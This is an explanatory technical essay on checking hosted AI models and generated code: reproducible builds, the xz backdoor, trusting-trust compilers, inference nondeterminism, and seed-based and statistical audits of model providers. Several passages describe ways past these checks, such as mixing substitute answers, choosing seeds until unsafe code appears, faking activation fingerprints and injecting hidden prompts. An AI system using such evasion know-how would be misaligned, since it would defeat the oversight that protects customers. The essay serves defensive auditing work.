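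The upload handler is part of a Python application, and Python is far behind on reproducible builds. The July 2026 report from Reproducible Builds (2026) summarizes *No Snake Oil*, a study of 12,180 popular releases on PyPI. Two automated rebuilding tools produced exactly the published file in only 15.4% and 19.1% of their rebuilds. A program that applies fixed rules to decide whether two differing packages are equivalent accepted 60.2% of one tool's rebuilds and 78.9% of the other's, counting only rebuilds that started from equivalent source code. This check accepts many harmless mismatches, but users have to trust its rules as well as the builders. Cannon (2026), in *What's missing to have reproducible builds on PyPI*, points out that Python packaging still has no defined way to make a build reproducible, and thinks one could be added without extra work for package publishers.

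The low rate matters because it makes a mismatch very weak evidence of tampering. Suppose attackers have tampered with one package in 1,000 and a tampered package never matches its rebuild. If 97% of honest packages match, about 3% of all mismatches are due to tampering, which is enough to justify looking at each one. If only 19% of honest packages match, the share falls to about 0.1%. In either case, a mismatch is much more suspicious when the package has matched at every earlier release.

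Rebuilding also gets harder with time. The same July report describes an attempt to rebuild 18,904 versions of Android apps that the app store F-Droid had once confirmed as reproducible. The researchers built 83% of them, and 94% of those were still identical. Missing dependencies caused 76% of the failures. A company that wants to check old releases should therefore keep its own copies of the libraries, and preferably rebuild each release on the day it comes out.

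### Flaws that every builder reproduces

The build server may be clean while the committed handler uses the raw file name, perhaps because a router replaced the safe call or the model wrote the unsafe line. The company's server and both outside builders start from this commit, follow the same instructions and get the same hash. The matching hashes correctly show that the package comes from that commit, but every copy has the same security hole. Levsen points out in his talk that software can build reproducibly and still be insecure.

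A reproducible-build check can catch an alteration between the commit and the release. Because it starts from existing source code, it gives no information about whether the promised model answered, whether the provider ran it properly, or whether the answer reached the developer intact.

### The xz backdoor

Even "the source code" can mean two different things, as the 2024 attack on xz showed. Linux distributions widely use xz to compress and unpack files. A maintainer calling himself Jia Tan spent about three years earning the project's trust, then released two versions, 5.6.0 and 5.6.1, with a backdoor. On some systems, it let the holder of a particular key run commands through ssh, the standard program for logging in to a remote machine. As Cox recounts in *Fifty Years of Open Source Software Supply Chain Security*, Andres Freund, a Microsoft developer, noticed in March 2024 that ssh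 was using too much processor time on his Debian machine and traced the problem to the xz library.

The project had a public repository where anyone could review changes, and it published a source archive with each release. Malka (2025), in *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*, explains how the attack exploited differences between the two. The malicious program was in the repository, disguised as test data, but it was inactive there. The instructions that activated it were only in the release archive, in a build script that Jia Tan had altered. Many distributions built from the archive, so they compiled source that differed slightly from what reviewers could see in the repository.

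Rebuilding from the archive would not have helped, because every honest builder would have produced an identical copy of the backdoor. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024) makes the same point about reproducible builds that start from a compromised archive. It examined roughly 61 Debian packages that popular internet-facing servers depend on and found that only 10 used the archive that the hosting site generates directly from the repository.

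A difference between the archive and the repository doesn't prove tampering, because honest archives often differ too. Maintainers add generated files, such as manual pages and setup scripts, to save other people work. In principle, a checker could regenerate these files and compare them. An engineer tried this for xz in *Verified Reproducible Tarballs* (2025) but gave up after failing to recreate the right versions of the tools. Finding the commit that belongs to a release can also be hard. The July report from Reproducible Builds cites a study of 2,984 Python packages in which the usual method, following the version label in the repository, failed for 15%.

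Malka suggests building the program from both sources and comparing the results, since extra manual pages should not change the compiled library. Malka tried this on NixOS, another Linux distribution. The two libraries were identical for both a clean version of xz and the backdoored one, because the malicious script first checked what kind of system it was on, and NixOS was not a target. The backdoored version produced different libraries only after Malka set a variable that the script checked for. The library built from the archive was then 258 kilobytes instead of 210 and contained a function known from published analyses of the backdoor.

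On a targeted system such as Debian, a double build would probably have raised an alarm before Freund did. But if Jia Tan had also put the altered script in the repository, both builds would have contained the backdoor, and its discovery would have depended on a reviewer noticing the script. *Build Code is Still Code* (2026) proposes preventing the compiling step from reading test files. This would have kept the backdoor out of the library whichever source the builder used.

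### Compromised build tools

Builders also rely on their tools, above all the compiler, which translates source code into a program that a machine can run. In a 1984 lecture, Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, described how a compiler could hide a backdoor that appears in no source code. The attacker adds two instructions to the compiler's source. One inserts a backdoor whenever the compiler translates a chosen program, such as the one that checks passwords. The other inserts both instructions whenever the compiler translates its own source. The attacker compiles this version once and then deletes the additions. The compiler's source is now clean, but any new compiler built from it with the existing one contains the same hidden instructions.

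Rebuilding the password program with that compiler reproduces the backdoor exactly. To catch this, David A. Wheeler developed diverse double-compiling, which brings in an unrelated compiler. Let *A* be the suspect compiler, *s* its published source code and *T* the unrelated compiler, and write *A*(*s*) for the program that *A* produces from *s*. The tester builds:

*B* = *T*(*s*)

*C* = *B*(*s*)

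and compares *C* with *A*(*s*).

*B* is a working copy of the suspect compiler. Its bytes differ from those of *A* because *T* translates code differently, but it should behave exactly as *s* specifies. If *A* has no backdoor, it translates *s* identically to *B*, so *C* matches *A*(*s*) bit for bit. If *A* contains Thompson's instructions, *A*(*s*) contains them too and *C* does not, unless *T* carries the same backdoor. The method needs a compiler whose output is reproducible, since otherwise a timestamp could cause the mismatch. *T* can be slow and have bugs, as long as it translates *s* correctly.

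Malka, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation*, showed that neither check detects a compromised build tool shared by all rebuilders, because the tool affects both sides of each comparison equally. Builders who all start with the same prebuilt tools are therefore not fully independent.

Bootstrappable builds address this by reducing the number of programs that builders have to trust without seeing how they were made. The GNU Guix distribution starts from a program of a few hundred bytes, small enough for a person to inspect, and builds its compilers and other tools from source in stages. Laurent Huberdeau's master's thesis, described in the February report from Reproducible Builds (2026), takes another approach. His C compiler can start from any standard Unix shell, the program that runs typed commands, so different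 builders could start from shells written by different people.

### Why a prompt is not source code

Méndez Veiga and Hänggi define source code as the text that a person originally typed. Taken literally, that definition would make the developer's prompt the source code of the upload handler and the hosted model a kind of compiler. An auditor could then verify the handler by sending the prompt again and comparing the answers.

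This doesn't work because a model normally draws its tokens at random. In the earlier example, the model chose between three continuations with probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. The chance that two answers agree at that point is 0.70² + 0.25² + 0.05², or about 56%. If a handler contained 20 independent choices like this one, two answers from the same unaltered model would be identical about once in 130,000 attempts. A later section covers ways of making a model repeat its answer.

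Unlike source code, a prompt also leaves most of what the program does unspecified. Thousands of different programs, some safe and some not, would satisfy "write a file-upload handler", so if a second request produces a different handler, the auditor still can't tell whether anyone changed the original. The auditor also can't store a closed model for later use, as one can an old compiler, and the provider will eventually retire it.

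Ordinary software has a milder version of this problem, because some build tools generate code while they run. *On the Variability of Source Code in Maven Package Rebuilds* (Dietrich and Hassanshahi, 2026) examines Java packages that Google and Oracle rebuild independently. In 85 releases of 28 popular packages, the rebuilders' source code was not equivalent to the original developers', mostly because of code generated during the build. When the researchers built one project ten times, the order of parts of a code generator's output varied between builds.

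The company therefore has to treat the model's answer as source code. It should store the generated handler, record its hash as soon as the answer arrives, and build every release from the stored copy. As with the session logs described earlier, a different hash at the commit would reveal a later change, and the company would still have the original text to compare. The prompt, model name and settings are also worth keeping as a record of the request, but they can't replace a lost handler.

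## Re-running the model to check its output

An auditor can keep random sampling from changing a model's answer between requests, either by fixing the sampling seed or by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the software always choose the most probable token. Anyone with the promised weights could then, in principle, repeat the developer's request and compare the two answers token by token. But the same model on the same machine often gives different answers even at temperature zero. Some researchers have tried to remove these differences, while others measure them to work out how large a difference an honest provider could produce.

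### Why temperature zero is not enough

Computers store a model's numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits and adds 0.4 to 100 twice gets 100 both times, because it rounds 100.4 to 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. Each of a model's scores depends on a huge number of such additions.

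Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a graphics processor (GPU) produces identical bits every time, because the programs that compute a model's answer rarely let the GPU's parallel cores add their results in whatever order they finish. Engineers often blamed this kind of addition for differences between runs, but *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025, gives a different explanation.

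The order of addition depends on the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together. With a large batch, each core can compute a whole sum for one request. With a small batch, that would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and then combines the parts. A customer's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server.

Most rounding differences have no visible effect. At temperature zero, they change the chosen token only if the two best candidates are almost tied. In the upload handler, `secure_filename` at 0.70 would always be chosen over `file` at 0.25. At temperature 1 with a fixed seed, rounding might move the 0.70 to 0.6998, and the line would change only if the draw fell between those two numbers, which happens once in 5,000 draws. But a long answer contains many tokens, and a single change can alter everything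 after it.

Thinking Machines Lab asked the open-weight model Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It received 80 distinct answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, found a similar pattern with Llama 3.1 8B. They generated answers one at a time, then repeated the requests on a busy server. The two versions typically agreed for hundreds of tokens, but once one token differed, very little of the remaining text matched. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and type of GPUs can also cause outputs to differ, and that the effect is strongest in reasoning models, where an early rounding difference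 can lead to a different chain of thought. A model that reasons at length before writing an upload handler could choose a different design on the second run, even if nobody had changed anything.

### Making a server repeat its answers

To remedy this, Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the kernels, the small programs that a GPU runs for each operation. Its batch-invariant kernels add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a separate speed test, a smaller model took 26 seconds to write 1,000 short answers with the usual software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds with an improved one.

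The slowdown has since shrunk. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes deterministic inference in the program SGLang, which builds on the new kernels. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts the overhead in SGLang at about 34%. The developer DeepSeek wrote its own batch-invariant kernels for training and inference, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) calls their overhead "minimal".

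Gond and colleagues object that these kernels slow down every request in a batch, even if only one needs a repeatable answer. In their test, SGLang generated 931 tokens per second for 11 ordinary requests. When one of the 11 required a repeatable answer, the speed for the whole batch fell to 415 tokens per second.

The LLM-42 system generates tokens with the usual fast kernels, then recomputes them in fixed-size blocks so that every check adds numbers in the same order. If the check produces a different token, the system keeps the checked one, discards everything after it and continues from there. Customers who asked for a repeatable answer receive only checked tokens, and other customers' requests skip the check. When one of 11 requests needed checking, LLM-42 generated 911 tokens per second. When every request needed checking, it had to regenerate at most 11% of the tokens.

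Two later systems also avoid rewriting the kernels. *CoRun* (2026) controls the shape of the data that the server passes to ordinary kernels, and reports 15% to 324% higher throughput than batch-invariant inference. *BlockLock* (2026) fixes the batch size and layout, so it cannot guarantee the same output at a different batch size.

Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested in *Vosti* whether the repeatable modes of SGLang and vLLM work in all conditions. They required two requests with the same prompt and starting random state to produce scores identical to the last bit at every position both runs reach. They varied the batch, the size of the pieces in which the server read a long prompt, and the reuse of stored work from earlier requests. They also compared scores computed during generation with scores computed by feeding in the finished text.

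Three of the four configurations passed every comparison with Llama 3.1 8B, but all four failed some comparisons of every kind with Gemma3-4B. The comparison between generated and finished text matters most for auditing, because an auditor saves time by feeding in the whole answer at once. On Gemma3-4B, one vLLM configuration produced identical scores in only 5 of 384 such comparisons. An auditor who required identical scores would have rejected an honest provider, although many of the differences were probably too small to change a token.

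Qin and colleagues then built an engine, also called Vosti, that produced identical scores in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. A machine-checked proof covers its scheduling and its reuse of stored work, though the proof assumes, among other things, that the compiler works correctly. Vosti is slower than the ordinary modes of vLLM and SGLang, and its guarantee holds only for one fixed combination of hardware and software.

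Qin and colleagues point out that an engine returning only zeros would satisfy their definition. A host could also load a 4-bit copy of a model into Vosti and repeat every answer exactly. Repeatability therefore helps a customer only if someone trustworthy runs the promised weights and compares the results.

### Reproducing an answer bit for bit

A provider can also leave its kernels unchanged and record the conditions that affect rounding. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) develops this approach for inspectors who might one day monitor an AI agreement between rival countries. These inspectors would have to assume that the operator cheats whenever it expects not to be caught.

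Cankaya ran unmodified inference software on rented GPUs and got identical bits whenever these conditions stayed the same:

- the model of GPU
- the versions of the software
- the number format of the weights
- the way the GPUs divided the model between them
- the number of requests in the batch

The content of the other requests did not affect the results, and two cards of the same type at different cloud companies gave identical results. The exceptions were some models stored as integers, including Kimi K2 Thinking, because one step in unpacking their weights can give different results depending on the order in which the cores finish.

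Most of these conditions rarely change, so the provider would mainly need to log the batch size at each step. A verifier could then require an exact match, and a dishonest provider could no longer blame a mismatch on rounding. The verifier would not need the same hardware. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the rounding of several Nvidia GPUs on an ordinary processor. When tested on one of the building blocks of Qwen3-4B, it correctly predicted all 71 million intermediate values.

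This imitation is slow, so the verifier would check only a random sample of answers. If a provider misreports a share *p* of its answers, the chance of catching at least one in *k* checks is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If 0.1% of answers are misreported, 3,200 random checks catch the provider about 96% of the time. A provider that serves a cheaper model to save money has to do so often, so random checks work well against it. They are much weaker against sabotage. If someone altered one upload handler in a million answers, the same 3,200 checks would find it about 0.3% of the time. To catch the change reliably, the developer would need to have that particular handler checked.

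Customers can't currently check a model's output by re-running it unless they have the provider's records. Hosts often use several types of GPU, and they update their software. In Cankaya's tests, updating Nvidia's CUDA software from version 11.8 to 12.1 changed the model's intermediate values by 1% to 5%. An outside auditor who doesn't know which hardware and software the host used needs a test that tolerates some variation from legitimate differences in them.

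### Token-DiFR: measuring each token's gap

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) introduces such a test. The name stands for divergence from reference, and one version, Token-DiFR, needs only the text of the answer. The customer and the provider first agree on a seed. After the provider answers, a verifier runs a trusted copy of the model over the finished text and works out which token the model should have chosen at each position.

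The method relies on how most inference software makes its random choices. Drawing one number between 0 and 1, as described earlier, is one way to pick a token with the right probability. Most current software instead adds random noise to every token's score and takes the token with the highest total:

totalᵢ = *z*ᵢ + *T* × *g*ᵢ

Here *z*ᵢ is the model's score for token *i*, *T* is the temperature and *g*ᵢ is the noise. The noise follows a particular distribution, named after the mathematician Emil Gumbel, which makes each token win exactly as often as its probability requires. The seed determines all the noise, so the provider and the verifier add the same amounts. At each position the verifier calculates:

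gap = (total of the verifier's preferred token) − (total of the provider's token)

The gap is zero if the two tokens are the same. A small gap means the choice was close and rounding might have changed it, while a large gap is hard to explain by rounding. The verifier caps extreme gaps and averages the result over many tokens.

This example uses two tokens from the upload handler at temperature 1, with made-up noise values. Log-probabilities can replace the scores because the two differ only by a constant.

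| Text so far | Candidate | Verifier's score | Shared noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `name =` | `secure_filename` | −0.36 | 0.20 | −0.16 |
| `name =` | `file` | −1.39 | 1.10 | −0.29 |
| `name = file` | `.` | −0.02 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| `name = file` | `[` | −3.91 | −0.10 | −4.01 |

Suppose the provider's answer continues with `file` and then a dot. At the first position, the verifier picks `secure_filename` instead, and the gap is −0.16 − (−0.29) = 0.13. The verifier then continues from the provider's text rather than its own token, so that one disagreement does not distort the rest of the comparison. At the second position, both pick the dot, so the gap is zero. The average gap over the two tokens is 0.065.

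A quantized copy could have caused the first gap. If the copy gave `secure_filename` a probability of 0.64 and `file` 0.30, its scores would be −0.45 and −1.20. Adding the same noise gives −0.25 and −0.10, so the copy would choose `file`. If the noise had instead been 1.50 and −0.40, the verifier's totals would have been 1.14 and −1.79, and the provider's choice of `file` would have left a gap of 2.93. A gap that large would suggest a wrong seed, a very different model or an edit made after the model finished.

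The customer should choose the seed. If a dishonest provider chose it, the provider could try seeds until the promised model happened to write the unsafe line, and that answer would pass the check. With a 25% chance per seed, this would take four attempts on average.

Checking is faster than generating because the verifier already has the whole text and can process all its positions together, typically handling three to five times as many tokens per second. According to the 2026 conference abstract of *DiFR*, shared seeds also make it possible to check any logged request afterwards. A company that kept its prompts, seeds and answers could therefore check an old upload handler months later, if the weights were still available.

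### How well Token-DiFR works

Karvonen and colleagues tested three open-weight models on 2,000 chat prompts, mostly at temperature 1. They compared honest runs, which used the promised settings on different equipment, with runs in which they deliberately changed one setting. For two of the models, the table gives the share of tokens that matched the verifier's choice. The verifier ran the vLLM software on an H200, a recent Nvidia GPU.

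| How the provider ran the model | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| As promised, on an H200 | 99% | 100% |
| As promised, on an older A100 | 99% | 97% |
| As promised, with Hugging Face's software | 99% | 95% |
| Conversation memory stored at 8 bits | 97% | 96% |
| Weights stored at 4 bits | 92% | 93% |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 97% | 99% |
| Wrong seed | 76% | 85% |

Karvonen and colleagues report that an honest provider's tokens match the verifier's over 98% of the time. Even with the wrong seed, most tokens match, because the next token in ordinary text is often almost certain. The share of matching tokens is therefore a crude measure, and the verifier learns more from the size of the gaps.

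With 300 tokens from Qwen3-30B-A3B, Token-DiFR separated the 4-bit copy from honest runs with an AUC of 0.9993, which is the probability that a batch from the 4-bit copy has a larger average gap than an honest batch. A stricter version, which counts only thresholds with at most 1% false alarms, was 0.977 at 300 tokens and 1.000 at 1,000 tokens. If an upload handler has about 300 tokens, four would be enough, compared with 2,000 handlers for the simple count of safe lines described at the start.

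Verifying code may take more tokens than these experiments suggest. The experiments used ordinary chat prompts, but code contains long stretches in which the next token is nearly certain. A quantized copy would usually choose the same tokens there, so the verifier would learn very little from them.

Differences in setup weaken the test, especially for Qwen3-30B-A3B. An honest run of that model on Hugging Face's software matched the verifier less often than a run with 8-bit conversation memory did. The honest run's average gap was 0.06, slightly more than the 4-bit copy's 0.05, not counting tokens that the verifier's settings would have excluded. Karvonen and colleagues therefore left the Hugging Face runs out of their main honest baseline, and they let the user decide whether such a difference is acceptable. Had they included those runs, the test might have looked much worse at detecting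 the 4-bit copy of this model.

Even with vLLM alone, mixing GPU types in the honest baseline made the smallest changes hard to detect. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the average gap could not reliably detect a temperature of 1.1, even with 10,000 tokens. When the provider and the verifier used the same GPU type and setup, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect it.

Token-DiFR also resisted a trick that defeats a simpler check. A verifier without the seed can still calculate how probable the trusted model considers each returned token, and quantization makes the tokens slightly less probable on average. A dishonest provider can hide this by lowering the temperature of the quantized copy. In the experiments, this reduced the simpler check almost to guessing, while Token-DiFR still detected the copy. (The next section covers tests that compare whole distributions of answers.)

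The researchers also simulated a bug that replaced 1% of token choices with a random pick from the top candidates. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the average gap did not reveal the bug when the pick was between the top two, but a score based only on the rare, very large gaps detected it with 10,000 tokens. A provider could run this kind of check on its own traffic. It might have exposed the 2025 fault at Anthropic that sometimes discarded the most likely token, as long as the reference copy did not have the same fault.

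An edited answer might also produce a few very large gaps, at the changed token and wherever the later text no longer follows naturally from it. Karvonen and colleagues did not test such edits. In honest runs of Llama 3.1 8B, about four tokens in 10,000 fell outside the verifier's permitted choices, so one such token would justify checking the line but would not prove tampering.

### An audit of five Llama hosts

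At temperature zero the noise disappears from the formula, so the verifier doesn't need a shared seed or any help from the provider. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues audited five companies hosting Llama 3.1 8B this way. They sent each company 2,000 prompts and collected about 500,000 tokens. They compared the average gaps with those from their own copies of the model, run at 16 bits, 8 bits, 4 bits, and with the conversation memory at 8 bits.

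Groq's score fell between those of the 16-bit copy and the copy with 8-bit conversation memory, which was consistent with its advertised setup. SiliconFlow's score was close to that of the 8-bit copy, as advertised. The tokens from Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more from the reference.

Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older chat template with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of their divergence, though the researchers did not measure how much. The researchers describe high scores as evidence of a different specification, not of a worse model. As with Kimi K2, an outdated template can make an honest host look dishonest, so a customer who finds a high score should first ask the host for its template and system prompt.

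Groq's low agreement score for Kimi K2 in the same month shows that good results for one of a company's models are weak evidence about its others. A dishonest host could also serve the proper model at temperature zero and a cheaper one at other temperatures. To check the requests developers normally send, an auditor needs a shared seed and knowledge of the host's sampling method.

### Activation fingerprints

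A provider can make checking much faster by sending a fingerprint of the model's activations with the answer. Activations are long lists of intermediate numbers that a model produces as it processes text, and they depend on the weights and on all the text so far. A fingerprint is a compressed version of one such list. The verifier runs its own copy of the model over the same text and compares its activations with the fingerprint.

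In Activation-DiFR, also by Karvonen and colleagues, the provider and the verifier use a shared seed to create the same random matrix. Each multiplies its activations by the matrix, which reduces thousands of numbers to a few, such as eight or 32, while roughly preserving the distances between lists. The verifier then measures the distance between the two short lists. Fingerprints from just two tokens distinguished a 4-bit copy of Qwen3-30B-A3B from honest runs with an AUC of 0.9997. Activations shift slightly even when the chosen token stays the same, so every token provides some evidence. An earlier method, TOPLOC, sends the largest activations and their positions. Activation-DiFR matched its accuracy with 25% to 75% less data.

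A matching fingerprint shows that the promised model can process the text and produce these activations, but not that it generated the text. Suppose a provider gets an upload handler with a security hole from a cheap model or an employee. The provider then feeds the prompt and the finished handler through the promised model and records the activations. The verifier does the same, so the fingerprints match.

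Karvonen and colleagues argue that this trick makes little economic sense because the provider still has to run the expensive model. That may be slightly too optimistic, since processing finished text takes less compute than generating it, which their own method takes advantage of. A saboteur would not care about the cost anyway. Token-DiFR makes the trick much harder because the customer's seed leaves the provider almost no choice about most tokens. For critical applications, Karvonen and colleagues recommend using both methods.

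### What the auditor needs to check hosted code

The auditor needs the promised weights, so for a closed model only the provider or a trusted party that holds a copy could run the check. Even the right weights may not be enough. *FLOATDOOR* (Loose, Mächtle and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker can make the same weights behave differently on different hardware. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) distinguishes tests that customers can run alone on returned text from stronger schemes, including fingerprints and shared seeds, that require the provider to take part.

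The auditor also needs every token the model saw. In a coding session, this includes the system prompt, the files the model read, the results of earlier tool calls and anything a router added. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) lists hidden prompts, injected content and hidden reasoning among the things that shape a commercial provider's answers. If the model planned the upload handler in 3,000 tokens of hidden reasoning, an auditor who gives the reference model only the visible prompt and code is running a different calculation, which could show large gaps even if the provider did everything correctly. A session log like the one described earlier would supply much of the missing text, but not what the provider or router added after the request left the developer's machine.

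Finally, the auditor needs the settings and the exact method of choosing tokens. Karvonen and colleagues did not test speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a model, in which a small model proposes several tokens and the large one accepts or rejects them. A provider that used it would have to record how it arrived at each token. They also did not test guided encoding, the restriction on output format that Moonshot recommends for tool calls. An auditor who did not apply the same restriction could count legitimate tokens as errors.

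When all of this is available, re-running can reveal a substituted model and many faults in how the provider ran the right one. It may also reveal an edit made to the code on its way to the developer. It can't detect flaws in code that the promised model itself writes. If the agreed seed leads the model to use the visitor's raw file name, the auditor's copy will produce the same token, and the gap will be zero.

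## Statistical tests on the model's answers

Checking an answer token by token requires the promised model's weights, the complete prompt and often a shared seed. A customer without these can still collect many answers from an endpoint and compare them as a group with answers from a reference model, which tests whether the endpoint serves the promised model. The customer can also compare them with answers saved earlier from the same endpoint to test whether it has changed since then. This second test also works for closed models, but it can only compare a model with its own earlier answers.

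### Comparing whole answers with a reference model

The simple test described at the start counted how many upload handlers contained the safe line and ignored the rest of each answer. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test that uses the whole text. The auditor sends each prompt several times to the endpoint and to the reference model. For every pair of answers to the same prompt, the auditor counts the positions at which both have the same token, a similarity measure known as the Hamming kernel. These counts give the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

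MMD = *A*(reference, reference) + *A*(endpoint, endpoint) − 2 × *A*(reference, endpoint)

*A* is the average number of matching positions for two answers drawn from the groups in brackets. If both groups come from the same model, answers from different groups match as often as answers from the same group, and the MMD is close to zero.

At one position in the upload handler, the reference model continues `name =` with `secure_filename`, `file` or a third token, with probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. Suppose a smaller model has probabilities of 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05. Two answers from the reference model agree at this position with probability 0.555, two from the smaller model with probability 0.485, and one answer from each model with probability 0.510. The MMD is 0.555 + 0.485 − 2 × 0.510 = 0.020. This equals the sum of the squared differences between the two models' probabilities, 0.10²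 + 0.10² + 0² = 0.020. For longer answers, the test adds these squares over all positions.

Real samples never give exactly zero, so the auditor needs to know how large an MMD could arise by chance alone. The auditor can pool the answers, shuffle them into two new groups at random and recalculate the MMD. After 1,000 shuffles, the p-value is the share of shuffles whose MMD was at least as large as the original. If eight shuffles meet that condition, the p-value is 0.008, and an auditor who accepts a 5% false-alarm rate would raise an alarm.

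The MMD with a Hamming kernel depends only on how often each token appears at each position, so it can miss changes in which tokens appear together. Suppose half of the reference model's handlers clean the file name and save the file, and the other half leave the name raw and reject the file. In a second model, half of the handlers clean the name and reject the file, and the other half save the file under its raw name, which is a security hole. Each step is equally common in both models, so the MMD is zero. Other kernels avoid this problem in theory but need far more answers in practice.

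Gao and colleagues tested the method on altered copies of five open-weight models, using 25 prompts and about ten answers per prompt. The median power was 77.4%, but results varied widely between models. The test always detected an 8-bit copy of Llama 3 70B but detected an 8-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B only 8% of the time, barely above its false-alarm rate. It also detected when a model had been given extra training on code by comparing how it continued Wikipedia articles, so the prompts don't have to be about the subject affected by the change.

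### An audit of 31 Llama endpoints

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints at nine companies selling access to Meta's Llama models, at a cost of less than a dollar per audit. They accepted an endpoint if its answers matched those of the published weights at either 32-bit or 16-bit precision. Eleven endpoints matched neither. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test and Amazon's failed several, while those at Azure, DeepInfra and Together all passed.

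Some of the differences were large. On the Wikipedia prompts, Perplexity's Llama 3 8B differed from the published model about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Its answers were also unusually repetitive, which could be due to a sampling setting rather than a different model. The researchers requested temperature 1 from every endpoint but could not check whether the endpoints used it.

Liang co-founded Together, one of the companies that passed. The paper discloses this and states that no provider learned of the results before publication. The researchers released their code and more than a million answers, so a skeptic can repeat the analysis.

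The audit depended on getting the reference model's chat template right. The standard Llama 3.1 template inserted the current date, but the input token counts that the companies reported showed that their endpoints did not use that template. The researchers therefore switched to the older one.

### One request per prompt

A provider could notice someone sending the same 25 prompts ten times each. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that avoids this repetition by sending each prompt to the endpoint only once. The auditor also sends each prompt 100 times to their own copy of the promised model, where the provider can't see the queries.

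The test then scores each answer. For each token, the auditor looks up its rank in the reference model's list of likely next tokens, takes the logarithm and averages over the answer, so less likely tokens raise the score. In the upload handler, `secure_filename` has rank 1 after `name =` and `file` has rank 2. An answer with ranks 1, 1, 2 and 1 scores (0 + 0 + 0.69 + 0) / 4, or 0.17. If 62 of the 100 reference answers score lower, the endpoint's answer gets a position of 0.62. When the endpoint serves the promised model, the positions from many prompts spread evenly between 0 and 1. A worse copy would tend to choose less likely tokens, so its positions would bunch toward 1. The Cramér–von Mises test measures how far the positions are from an even spread.

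Zhu and colleagues compared this test with the MMD test at 100 requests each. They varied the share of answers that came from a quantized copy from 0% to 100% and averaged the detection rate over that range. A test that could not detect the copy would average about 5%, its false-alarm rate.

| Quantized copy | Rank test, chat | MMD, chat | Rank test, code | MMD, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit | 64% | 63% | 59% | 35% |
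| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 59% | 50% | 46% | 33% |
| Gemma 2 9B, 4-bit | 39% | 21% | 14% | 17% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 8-bit | 13% | 16% | 9% | 14% |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 5% | 9% | 4% | 6% |
| Gemma 2 9B, 8-bit | 5% | 4% | 5% | 5% |

Both tests could barely detect the 8-bit copies of Mistral and Gemma. The rank test did worse on programming tasks than on chat for all three 4-bit copies, probably because so many tokens in code are nearly certain. A company that mainly buys code may therefore learn more about the weights by asking for ordinary prose.

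Hidden instructions were much easier to detect. When the researchers secretly added a system prompt meant to disable a model's safety training, the rank test averaged at least 86%. This is encouraging for customers of relays that insert their own text, though milder instructions would presumably be harder to detect.

The rank test is also less sensitive to formatting. One of Hugging Face's endpoints left out the space at the start of every answer from Mistral 7B. The missing space moved every character by one position, and the MMD test flagged the endpoint in every trial. After the researchers restored the space, the MMD test flagged it in only 21% of trials. The rank test flagged the endpoint in 19% of trials even with the space missing.

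### Why mixing in the real model hides a substitute

A dishonest provider can save money on only some requests and answer the rest with the promised model. Suppose a share *q* of the answers comes from the substitute. For any token, the customer then receives this mixture of probabilities:

*p*(endpoint) = (1 − *q*) × *p*(promised) + *q* × *p*(substitute)

Subtracting *p*(promised) from both sides gives:

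*p*(endpoint) − *p*(promised) = *q* × [*p*(substitute) − *p*(promised)]

Mixing in a fraction *q* of answers from another model multiplies every difference in probability by *q*. The MMD adds up the squared differences, so it is multiplied by *q*². If a fifth of the upload handlers come from the smaller model, the probabilities become 0.68, 0.27 and 0.05, and the MMD falls from 0.020 to 0.02² + 0.02² = 0.0008, a twenty-fifth of its former size.

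The MMD that chance produces shrinks in proportion to the number of answers. To make the smaller signal stand out equally well, the auditor needs about 25 times as many answers, and in general 1/*q*² times as many. Zhu and colleagues prove a matching result for their own test, in which the number of prompts grows in inverse proportion to a squared distance. If 250 answers are enough to detect a full substitution, the requirement grows like this:

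| Share of answers from the substitute | Answers needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 250 |
| 50% | 1,000 |
| 20% | 6,250 |
| 10% | 25,000 |
| 1% | 2,500,000 |

The same arithmetic applies to accidental faults. In August 2025, Anthropic misrouted 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. An outside tester whose requests were misrouted at that rate would have needed about 15,600 times as many answers to detect the fault as to detect one that affected every request.

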